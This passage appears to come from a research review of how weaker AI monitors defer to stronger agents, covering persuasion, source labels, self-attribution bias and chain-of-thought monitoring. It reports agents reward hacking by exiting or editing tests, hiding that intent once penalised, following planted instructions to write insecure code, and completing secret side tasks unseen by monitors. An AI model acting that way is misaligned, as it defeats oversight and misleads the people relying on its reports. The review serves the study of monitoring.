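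The scores count switches in both directions, so they don't show how many right answers the receivers lost. Accuracy results suggest that some of the switching was worthwhile. Discussion helped most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally reduced accuracy on sentiment, the easiest. Small receivers gained more from large senders than large receivers gained from small ones, as expected if deferring to a stronger model is often justified.

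A measure that ignores the direction of persuasion is even harder to interpret. In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had models with assigned personas argue over propagandistic statements. They included four Qwen 1.5 models of 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, each used as both persuader and receiver. Varying both sizes within one family is a good design for this question, but Roy measured persuasion by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the receiver's beliefs before and after. A receiver that goes from 80% to 20% confidence in a true claim gets the same score as one that goes from 20% to 80%, so the model whose beliefs move furthest could be the most gullible or the quickest to correct itself.

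### One advocate or two

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) compared one-sided and two-sided argument using the same cases and many of the same arguments. The study tested 20 model set-ups as judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. In the one-sided test, a model decided a case from the facts alone, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against and decided again. In the two-sided test, it read arguments for both parties, each written by a different model from a group of four.

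The two-sided test measured how often the stronger advocate won. Each advocate argued for either party at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would side with each advocate about half the time. The table shows the win rates for the most unequal pair of advocates in six of the set-ups.

| Judge | Switched after one argument | Switched when it also saw its own first decision | Stronger advocate's win rate | Verdict changed when the parties' order was reversed |
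|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 76% | 59% | 90% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 93% | 69% | 82% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 75% | 90% | 72% | 35% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% | 63% | 58% |

A single argument changed 75% of Mistral Small's decisions but only 17% of GPT-5.1's. The two judges looked equally resistant when two advocates argued, with the stronger advocate winning 72% of the time before each. GPT-5-nano was among the easiest judges to move with one argument, though it seemed the most resistant of all in the two-sided test.

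Suttle and Lillis think this happens because the small models can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. A judge that finds every argument convincing will agree with whichever one it is given alone, and will choose almost at random between two. The effect of order supports this explanation. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in 58% of the reversed cases, and random choice would have changed it in half. But its choices weren't entirely random, because the stronger advocate still won 63% of the time. The explanation fits some small models better than others. Qwen3-8B consistently favoured one party in most of the cases, and Suttle and Lillis think it was probably less persuadable than the 32B version in the two-sided test.

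Random variation could account for much of the strongest judges' switching. Without any argument, GPT-5.1 gave its usual answer to a case 93% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to 13% of cases. That is not far below the 17% that switched after an argument. GPT-5-nano gave its usual answer only 72% of the time, but two runs would still disagree in at most 40% of cases, about half of its observed switching. A study that asks each question once before the argument and once after should also include a group that answers twice without seeing an argument.

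These cases have no agreed right answer, so a switch isn't necessarily a mistake. But they show that a monitor that seems steady when judging an argument between an agent and a critic may just be guessing. Reversing the order in which the two argue is an easy way to check.

### Good and bad advice to an agent at work

In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), an agent carried out tasks and could follow or ignore messages from an adviser. The agent had to find a safe download for a video game among websites that carried malware, choose the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or merge the one pull request out of four that safely fixed a vulnerability. GPT-5 was the adviser throughout. It had information identifying the best choice and instructions either to recommend that choice or to steer the agent away from it.

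The six agents, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average when working alone. Good advice raised their success rate by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Given these averages, an agent that reads every adviser's messages benefits overall only if more than about two-thirds of the advisers are honest.

An agent's skill at the task did not clearly protect it from malicious advice. The correlation between success when working alone and success under malicious advice was 0.28 (p = 0.25). With only 18 combinations of model and environment, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.66, so skill may still help. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the websites, which had only four tasks, and 10 points on the pull requests. The adviser had the advantage of knowing the answer, but it evidently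 did not need to be more capable than the agent, since several of the agents are newer and probably more capable than GPT-5.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the agents to rate the action the adviser had recommended, from −1 if it would defeat the task to 1 if it would best advance it. Malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54. Each of the six models, on average, rated good advice above zero and malicious advice below zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash separated the two most clearly and also lost the least to malicious advice, 27.8 points.

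Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser naively. The ratings do show that, in many cases, the agents were not simply unable to evaluate it. But asking for a rating may make a model look for problems it would otherwise have missed, just as one added question helped Xu's monitors notice misplaced data. The agents may have followed the bad advice without ever checking it, rather than after recognising it as bad.

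The proposed remedy, a "vigilance harness", forces the check. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. A second rates that action without access to the adviser's message, and a third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The harness keeps a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, λ, which starts at 0.5 and changes with each rating, and a fixed estimate of the agent's own ability, τ. When the recommended action differs from the one chosen without the adviser, the harness follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ.

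Under malicious advice, the harness recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 lost points. A simpler fix, a prompt warning that advice could be helpful or manipulative, recovered 18.1. Under good advice, the harness removed 17.2 of the 19.9 points that the advice had added, and the prompt removed 15.6. On average, an agent with the harness did about as well as it would have without reading the advice, which doesn't support Robinson and colleagues' claim that the harness largely keeps the benefits of good advice.

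The formula explains why. For a task with a single decision, a rating of v gives

λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × v × |v|

Even a perfect rating raises λ only to 0.75. If the agent's own success rate is 70%, the harness follows contrary advice only when v is above about 0.89. A less cautious setting would let through more good advice but also more bad advice. If the ratings separated good advice from bad more clearly, the harness could keep more of the good and block more of the bad. That separation depends on how well the model checks the action.

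### Receiver, sender or gap

| Study | Receiver's weakness | Sender's strength | The gap itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Explains much of the switching, although weak receivers also have more lucky answers to lose | Small effect | Not separated from the two levels |
| Roy | Varies size, but the measure can't tell gullibility from correction | Same problem | Same problem |
| Laustsen and colleagues | The receiver matters most, but its size is an unreliable guide | Smaller effect, with no consistent advantage for large senders in mixed pairs | No consistent sign of it in the Gemma and Qwen pairs |
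| Suttle and Lillis | Smaller models usually switch more after one argument, but not when two advocates argue | Matters when advocates compete, and not varied in the one-sided test | Not tested |
| Robinson and colleagues | Skill at the task is not a clear protection | Not varied | Not tested |

The best-supported finding is that persuasion depends on the receiving model, but a model's weakness is only loosely related to how easily it is persuaded. Two models of similar size can differ greatly in how readily they change position, and training may matter as much as ability. A monitor's benchmark scores are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how many correct objections it abandons.

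### From answering questions to looking for faults

A monitor could be easier to persuade than the models in these tests because it reviews work that is usually right, so an explanation from the agent deserves more credit than one from a sender that always defends a wrong answer. It could also be harder to persuade because it can inspect the work itself. Among the three environments that Robinson and colleagues built, malicious advice lowered performance least in the choice between pull requests, where the advised agent could read the code, but the drop was still 25.8 points.

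Instructions to look for faults seem to help. When Zhao and colleagues told receivers to identify misleading statements and explain why they should be ignored, several models were persuaded of wrong answers less often. Some of the gain may come from extra reasoning, because those receivers also had to write out an evaluation, while the ordinary prompt allowed only a single-letter answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that the instruction can also stop a model from accepting a valid correction. The warning prompt in *Under the Influence* had that effect, and on the pull requests it recovered less than one point of the loss from malicious advice. A general warning about manipulation apparently helps little when the receiver needs to find a specific flaw in code.

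Many monitors read the output and its explanation together, so they form no verdict before seeing the explanation. An operator could have the monitor judge the output alone and record its objections before reading the explanation. This would at least show which approvals depended on the explanation. Whether it would also make the monitor less likely to defer depends on the model. On the sarcasm task, Llama-70B's influence score on Qwen-72B was 0.76 when Qwen couldn't see its own earlier answer and 0.13 when it could. Qwen's influence score on Llama was 0.53 either way.

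The Claude models went in the opposite direction on the legal cases. Sonnet 4.5 switched five times as often when the prompt included its own first decision, followed by the opposing argument as a reply from the user. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, which suggests that an agent's rebuttal might have less influence if the monitor received it as a document to inspect rather than a message from the user. None of these studies tested that. Until one does, an operator who lets agents answer a monitor's objections should count how many correct objections the monitor keeps after the reply, using the same model and message format as in deployment.

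## What changes when the monitor is told who produced the output

In most of the experiments so far, stronger agents also made different errors or gave different arguments. An experimenter can remove both differences by showing a monitor the same text twice and changing only the stated author, an endorsement or the author's track record. If the verdicts differ by more than they would between two identical runs, the information about the source caused the difference.

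In the grids, a monitor with a constant standard could look more lenient with strong agents. When the errors are the same, a higher false acceptance rate means the monitor has lowered its standard or searched less carefully. Both count as deference, but not necessarily excessive deference, because a monitor that doesn't know the labels are random has some reason to trust a senior engineer's code more than a trainee's.

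### Famous names and "your own selection"

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post on each of ten topics. The same models then picked the best post on each topic and rated all 30 posts, which were labelled with no model names, the true names or one of two sets of swapped names.

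Labeling a post as Claude's raised its scores and labeling it as Gemini's lowered them, whichever model had written it. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when they had no label, 11% under its own name and 51% under Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without a label, 60% under its own name, 54% under ChatGPT's and 18% under Gemini's. Votes moved by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by 12 at most. A judge can vote for only one post, so a small change in its opinion can change its vote.

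Saraf and colleagues partly attribute the swapped-name results to models favouring posts labelled as their own. Brand reputation explains the results better, since Gemini rated posts lower when they carried its own name. But a brand name is a poor measure of capability, because each company sells models of very different strengths. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the study used only ten topics and there is no correct answer to which post is best.

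Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed reputation as a factor by naming no model. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no stories, so there was no prose style to recognise. For each judge, the team paired selections that the judge had rated about equally without labels, then presented them as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model".

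Judges scored selections 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the selections were labelled as their own than when they were labelled as another model's, depending on the quality being rated. The true source made almost no difference. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. All ten judges favoured work labelled as their own, but in different ways. Compared with its unlabelled ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and left them almost unchanged for work labelled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

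In a second test, on research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1. Most of these judges gave work a lower score when told that another language model had produced it, which is the opposite of deference. But the label included no information about how good the other model was.

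### Monitors that review their own actions

A monitor can also infer the author from the layout of a conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking ten models to rate a code change or other action. In one, a user pasted the action into a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the other, the action appeared as the model's own earlier output, and the model rated it in the same reply or the next one.

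Models rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions were presented as the models' own. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated code changes that passed their tests from those that failed, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated code from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

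In another test, the team planted comments in software projects with instructions to write insecure code, and kept the changes in which the model followed them. In one setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve such a change when it was presented as their own. In a simulation where an assistant could leak confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had apparently just sent the email itself. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

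Khullar and colleagues found that telling a monitor in a new conversation that it had written the code changed its average rating by less than 0.5 on a ten-point scale in most cases. Chae and colleagues put more emphasis on labels, but the effect they found is similar in size. Their average effect of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and 0.5 is about 5% of a ten-point one. Khullar and colleagues call the explicit label weak because the conversational layout had a much larger effect.

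This bias favours a model's own work rather than a stronger model's. In the coding tests it was much smaller, and often absent, when the code came from another model, so it would mostly not affect a weak monitor reviewing a strong agent. But it can distort a study of the capability gap. The natural comparison at a gap of zero is a model reviewing its own work. If that review takes place in the conversation where the model did the work, the false acceptance rate at zero will be too high, and any rise in deference as the gap widens will look smaller than it is. Starting a new conversation for each review avoids the problem, and Khullar and colleagues recommend the same to operators.

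### Experts who endorse a wrong answer

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) attached statements of authority to wrong answers and compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones. Average accuracy across five models fell by 11 to 17 percentage points on factual questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. On four sets of paired replies, where the correct choice was the reply people preferred, average accuracy changed by −1 to +8 points.

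The 8-point gain is odd, since the authority always supported the wrong reply. Wang and colleagues suggest that a citation prompts the model to check more thoroughly. A low starting score could also explain the gain. The five models averaged 66% on that set before the authority statement and 74% after it, but they averaged 73% on the same set with no cue in a separate test of majority opinion. On the factual questions, the starting scores in the two tests differed by no more than 5 points, so the losses there are probably real.

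An expert's opinion is also better evidence about chemistry than about which reply people prefer, so a sensible judge would give it more weight on the factual questions. The factual questions had ten options and the preference questions had two, so the losses are hard to compare directly.

Reasoning protected models only on some subjects. DeepSeek-R1 lost 3 points on mathematics, where the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 lost 27, but both lost 17 or 18 points on history and 12 on psychology. A model that can work out the answer has less reason to rely on an expert, and long reasoning helps more with a calculation than with recalling a date. A reasoning model built from Llama 3.3 lost more than Llama 3.3 on every subject except chemistry.

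Changing the endorser's stated expertise comes closer to changing an agent's stated capability. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), models moved further towards the endorsed answer when the endorser was more expert. DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of a set of medical questions correctly without help. A misleading endorsement lowered its accuracy by about 2 percentage points when it came from the least expert source and by 36 when it came from the most expert. *Who Endorsed It?* treats this as a bias, but a model that gets nearly half the questions wrong would usually be right to believe a specialist. The model had no way of knowing that the experimenters had chosen wrong endorsements.

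An opposing argument can still lower a model's accuracy more than the expert label attached to it. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) kept the evidence and the opposing answer fixed and varied whether the answer was attributed to an expert. One version also kept the argument identical. GPT-4o-mini first answered 244 questions with 91.8% accuracy. After an expert disagreed, it abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers and corrected 70% of its wrong ones. Because most of its first answers were correct, it lost about 62 correct answers and gained 14, so accuracy fell by 19.7 points. The expert label accounts for 4.9 of those points, and the same disagreement without the label would have caused the other 14.8.

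The effect of labeling the source an expert varied among newer models. When the source gave an answer without an argument, GPT-5.6-terra reversed its decision 6.8 percentage points more often if the source was labeled an expert. Grok-4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 individually showed no significant effect, and Opus hardly ever reversed its decision. When the arguments were identical, the expert label still increased reversals in the pooled results for the four models.

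Giving the expert a track record increased the label's effect by only 0.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.6 points for GPT-5.6-terra. Warning that the expert might be wrong reduced the effect by 5.2 and 4.4 points, respectively. If the models were judging reliability, the track record should have affected them at least as much as the title did, so they may have been responding mainly to how confident the description sounded.

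### A false verdict before the judge begins

Tools might be expected to protect a monitor from such cues, since it can check for itself. Brown and colleagues tested this by giving their false note from a domain expert to judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The note claimed that the agent's work met all the requirements or that it left some unmet, whichever contradicted the judge's own earlier verdict. Combining their counts from five sets of tasks gives the following results:

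| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

The worst single result was Qwen's on database tasks, where it gave up 36 of 47 correct verdicts. On average, the expert's note overturned 31% of correct verdicts, and even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 11%.

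The note was right only when the judge had been wrong, which was about a quarter of the time. A real expert should be right much more often, so changing a verdict to match the note is not always excessive. At the rates in the table, Opus would gain accuracy if the note were right in more than 37% of disagreements, and Sonnet if it were right in more than 25%. If the expert and Opus made independent errors, an expert who was right about two-thirds of the time would be accurate enough to help Opus.

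Deference is much harder to defend when the judge has already settled the question. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached the new database and that the migration had succeeded, then failed the work and wrote that it was deferring to the expert. Brown and colleagues classify 75% of the harmful reversals by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet as this kind of over-trust. The two open-weight judges more often stopped searching early or made up a reason. About a third of the helpful reversals came from a check the judge had previously skipped, and 29% came from adopting the note. In the rest, the judge reconsidered evidence it already had.

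These results don't support the idea that weaker monitors defer more. Across all five sets, Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and lost the largest share of its correct verdicts when the note was added. Sonnet's resistance may partly reflect a preference for its own work, because it had produced the work in two of the sets. On the other three, Sonnet lost 21% of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss 22%, Opus 40% and Qwen 41%. Four judges are too few to establish a trend.

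Notes that claim success are the biggest concern for operators, because they can make a monitor accept bad work. On four sets of tasks, these notes overturned fewer correct verdicts than notes claiming failure. But on repairs to real software, notes claiming success overturned 36% of correct rejections, while notes claiming failure overturned 21% of correct approvals.

In another test with Sonnet, the team kept the claim nearly constant and changed its source. The note listed types of faults supposedly in the agent's work, and the score was the share of previously unreported faults that the judge then reported.

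| Stated source of the claim | Share of remaining faults the judge added |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 79.8% |
| Reviewer | 68.5% |
| No source | 61.9% |
| Automated checker | 53.5% |
| Earlier AI judge | 38.1% |

Most of the effect remained when no source was named, so the claim itself mattered more than the expert's standing. The claim had less influence when it was attributed to an AI than when it was anonymous. *The Silent Judge* also found that judges gave the most credit to experts, less to people in general, and the least to language models. These results give some reason to doubt that a monitor will trust an agent merely because it is an AI with a strong reputation, though none of these notes described the AI judge as especially capable.

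The wording and position of the notes also mattered. Notes that asserted the faults were present scored 46% to 65%, while notes that asked the judge to check for them scored 22% to 24%. Placing a note in the middle of the record of the agent's work, where an agent's own explanation would normally appear, moved the judge about half as much as placing it in the judge's instructions.

A one-line warning told Sonnet, the judge, that prior reviews might be unreliable or adversarial and that it should reach its own conclusion. The warning reduced the share of correct verdicts that Sonnet abandoned from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues stress that the second drop is larger, but Sonnet's first verdict was right about three times as often as it was wrong. Per 100 tasks, the warning would therefore save nearly 10 correct verdicts and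 lose between 4 and 5 corrections. That makes it useful when prior reviews are as unreliable as these, but harmful when the reviewer is competent.

### Relying on a partner with a known record

Titles such as "domain expert" leave a model to guess how reliable the source is. Chu and Huang removed this guesswork by telling seven models how each partner behaved and the loss from each choice. GPT-5.6 Sol chose an optimal action in 99.0% of decisions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score, 80.9%. Because each scenario had three decisions, the share of scenarios without a mistake was lower, ranging from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 96.9% for Sol.

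Many of the errors were overly cautious. In 32 scenarios, checking a partner first cost more than it was worth, but Gemini 3.8 Flash paid for the check in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. Six of the seven models bought such checks, 108 in total, and 61 of those could not have improved any later decision. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 to test a junior member of an archive team when the result would reduce the expected loss by only 0.046. Models also skipped some checks that were worth buying.

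The models usually responded to a partner's record. In one pair of scenarios, the best choice was to keep an ordinary contract after a success and switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they chose too much in both cases. They picked the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed one after a failure. Giving models the exact probabilities corrected some errors and introduced others.

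So a model that defers to a confident expert may still be overcautious when it has explicit figures and nobody is trying to persuade it. This suggests excess deference isn't a general unwillingness to check. Chu and Huang did not test whether the same models are as careful when the partner also writes a fluent explanation.

### Changing only the agent's stated capability

No published experiment appears to hold an agent's outputs fixed and vary only what the monitor is told about the agent's capability, though several come close. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, two identical copies of GPT-4.1-nano differed by 35 percentage points in how often they deferred when one was described as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee". The labels seem to have made the senior copy more resistant rather than the junior copy more deferential.

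A real difference in ability had a larger effect than rank (0.71 against 0.30 on a standardised scale). When GPT-3.5-turbo worked with the more capable GPT-4.1-nano and neither had a rank, it deferred 34 points more often than a model paired with an equal. But the stronger partner also wrote different messages, so better arguments may explain some of the effect.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) has the same difficulty. It reports an effect of "perceived expertise" after replacing a model's misleading peers with larger ones, which changed what the peers wrote as well as how expert they seemed. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) changed only a displayed description. A model that assigned work to other models consulted the risky one first in 12.3% of tasks, and in 33.9% after the experimenters changed the capability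 tier shown beside it. Because the model made this choice before reading any answers, the result doesn't show whether it would accept the answer it received.

The best experimental design to copy comes from research on people. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code whose supposed authors differed in seniority and in whether they had used AI. The experimenters assigned the code and the AI disclosure at random. Seniority biased the reviews, but AI disclosure did not.

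An experimenter could show AI monitors correct and wrong code changes, either with no statement about the author or with a statement that the author solves 40%, 70% or 95% of similar tasks. The author should be an invented model, so that a real model's reputation doesn't affect the results. Every monitor would judge every change under each condition, each time in a new conversation. If a monitor accepted more of the wrong changes as the stated percentage rose, it would be deferring to capability alone. Comparing that increase with the Bayesian rule would show whether it was excessive, and repeating the test with weak and strong monitors would show whether weak ones respond more.

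The experimenter could also vary what the monitor is told about its own ability. Telling the same monitor that it solves 50% or 90% of such tasks changes the apparent gap without changing the monitor's real ability, the code or the author's stated ability. This is impossible in the grids, where a larger gap always requires a different agent or monitor. A monitor told that it is weak might become less decisive about everything, so the design also needs trials that describe the monitor's ability but not the author's.

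### Hiding the author

Because labels can distort verdicts, Saraf and colleagues recommend hiding them as standard practice. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, applied the idea to groups of models that exchange answers. They removed the markers that let a model tell its own earlier answer from a peer's, so that it could not favour either because of who wrote it. In their experiments, models gave too much weight to peers' answers far more often than to their own.

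Removing identity labels can eliminate much of the bias. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models showed very little preference for votes from their own model family when no agent was labeled. The preference grew when labels were added, and when the labels were false, it followed the labeled family instead of the real one.

Style can still reveal an author. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that most judges rated their own outputs more favourably even when the sources were anonymous. Some of that preference may have reflected better work, because self-preference disappeared from Chae and colleagues' unlabelled ratings once they controlled for quality and each judge's severity. Their task had no prose to recognise, though, so it can't show how judges treat anonymous writing. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) goes beyond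 removing names and tries to disguise the author. For their research proposals, Chae and colleagues had a separate model rewrite everything in a uniform style. Rewriting code is riskier, since it might add a bug or remove the one the monitor should catch.

Hiding who produced the output also doesn't remove a strong agent's subtle mistakes or the monitor's own blind spots. The verifiers in the large grid saw no names and still accepted more errors from stronger agents, and models accepted their own wrong medical answers even when the author was hidden.

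The main drawback of hiding the agent's identity from the monitor is that the monitor can't use the agent's track record, which it may need to make the best decision. An operator can keep the record out of the prompt and use Bayes' rule to combine it with the monitor's verdict afterwards. The track record then counts only once, with a weight the operator chooses.

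## Weaker monitors that read a stronger agent's reasoning

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning trace usually catch far more misbehaviour than monitors that see only its actions, even when the monitor is the weaker model. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests, weak models were easier to persuade when a trace accompanied the argument. Hiding an agent's name and explanations keeps a monitor from deferring to them, and an operator might hide the trace for the same reason, since it comes from the same model and is usually much longer than the explanations.

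### GPT-4o and a stronger model that cheated

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model that was still in training and was OpenAI's most capable at the time. The reasoning model had to add features to software projects until a set of tests passed. Training rewarded passing the tests whether or not the features worked, so the model sometimes cheated, which researchers call reward hacking.

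Two hacks spread to nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the team could find them with a simple search and count how many each monitor had caught. One version of the monitor saw the agent's tool calls and final outputs, and the other also saw the agent's reasoning trace. The team gave the trace to the weaker GPT-4o-mini as well.

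| Monitor | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Caught overall | Chance that an approved run contains a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without the trace | 40% | 80% | 60% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, with the trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with the trace | 17% | 6% | 12% | 9.3% |

The last column is illustrative and assumes that 10% of runs contain one of these hacks and that each monitor wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On those assumptions, GPT-4o's approval is strong evidence that a run contains none of these hacks when it has read the trace, while GPT-4o-mini's approval is almost no evidence.

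The reasoning trace helps because the agent often states its plan there. In one run, the agent noted that the tests checked only one function, that a real solution would be hard, and that it could make the function always return "true". A monitor can catch this mainly by reading the trace, but with only the code it would have to work out what the code should have done. A monitor that is weak at programming can therefore catch a much stronger agent if the agent writes down its intentions.

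The table also puts a rough upper limit on deference. If the trace had persuaded GPT-4o that the agent's work was fine, GPT-4o would have missed some hacks that it caught from the actions alone. It caught 60% of the hacks from the actions alone and missed only 5% with the trace, so reading the trace overturned at most 5 of every 60 correct objections, or about 8%. The real figure is probably lower, because Baker and colleagues' plot shows almost no hacks that the monitor caught without the trace but missed with it. In Brown and colleagues' tests, by comparison, a false note from an expert overturned 31% of correct verdicts.

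Baker and colleagues print two of GPT-4o's remaining errors. In both, GPT-4o identified what the agent had done but excused it. It accepted an early exit because the agent had also written some working code, and it accepted skipped tests because it judged that they covered only optional features.

GPT-4o-mini's 12% is weak evidence about the capability gap, because the model often gave no verdict despite clear instructions, and Baker and colleagues suspect that it had trouble with long prompts. Still, it read the same records as GPT-4o, so comparing the two helps show why it failed. Baker and colleagues call a trace faithful, with respect to some behaviour, if it contains all the information needed to predict that behaviour, and legible if the monitor can extract that information. A trace in French may be faithful but illegible to a monitor that reads only English. If one monitor succeeds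 where another fails on the same record, the information was there and the second monitor couldn't use it. By that test, most of GPT-4o-mini's misses were failures to use information that was in the trace.

### Rewarding the agent for an innocent-looking trace

If a monitor can spot bad intentions in a trace, developers could penalise the agent for having them. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less capable agent that could edit the tests it was supposed to pass. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the agent's edits. The GPT-4o monitor saw only the trace.

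Without any penalty, the agent cheated more as training went on, but it was so open about it that the monitor caught nearly every case by halfway through training. The team then trained another agent that earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag it. This agent cheated less and wrote more real solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, it considered sensible fixes and talked about double-checking some functions, then changed a test to make it pass.

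In the earlier illustration, if a monitor catches almost no hacks, an approved run still has about a 10% chance of containing one, the same as with no monitor. The monitor is as capable as before and can still read the whole trace, but training has shaped the trace to satisfy a reader, so it is now effectively an explanation.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that also saw the actions would probably have caught such crude edits. They think more complex hacks may be hard to carry out without reasoning about them openly, but expect this to become easier as models improve. Subtler pressure could have a similar effect. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its training tasks that the monitor exposed, which removed the hacks that agents wrote about but left any they didn't mention. The team found no sign that this made traces less honest.

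### More thinking by the monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's account of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, extends the comparison to 24 test environments. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, so it depends on both the monitor and the agent. Some tests change the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out why the agent's behaviour changed. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor has to identify which one the agent used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the agent cheated.

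OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that approves everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25. The hypothetical code reviewer in the first section's table has a TPR of 90% for both agents and would score 0.675 on the weaker agent's changes and 0.45 on the stronger agent's.

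In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the trace than with actions and outputs alone. OpenAI then kept GPT-5 Thinking as the agent and varied the monitor. More capable monitors generally did better, and monitors that could reason did better when they reasoned for longer. In a separate comparison with o4-mini as the agent, extra thinking improved the monitor's score faster when the monitor could see the trace than when it could see only the actions and the answer.

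An operator with a weak trusted monitor can therefore recover some of its lost accuracy by letting it reason for longer, and this helps more when the monitor can read the agent's trace. Longer reasoning gave the monitor nothing new to read, so some of its errors must have come from failing to use information it already had. That failure could include deference, but it could equally be careless reading of a long record. Extra reasoning also doesn't reliably correct bias, since it didn't consistently help when Khullar and colleagues had models review their own actions.

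OpenAI also trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly in capability, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI suggests this is because a larger model can do more of its thinking internally before writing each word. Two agents could therefore be equally far ahead of a monitor on benchmarks, yet one could be much harder to oversee. The team trained each model only once, and one was well off the trend.

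A smaller experiment comes close to comparing a trace directly with an explanation. After an agent had answered, OpenAI asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done something "sketchy". Monitors improved when they read the agent's reply, and improved more when they also read its new trace. The agent apparently revealed more in that trace than in its reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question.

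### Hidden side tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a preliminary test in January 2026 that varies the strength of both the agent and the monitor. Each agent received a main task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, and a secret side task, such as copying a phrase to a file or installing a package with a known security flaw. The monitor saw the main task and the record of the agent's work, and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else.

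METR measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it about half the time. Monitors with longer horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer horizons finished more of them uncaught. When the monitors couldn't see any traces, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's also predicted how often the agent finished its side task uncaught.

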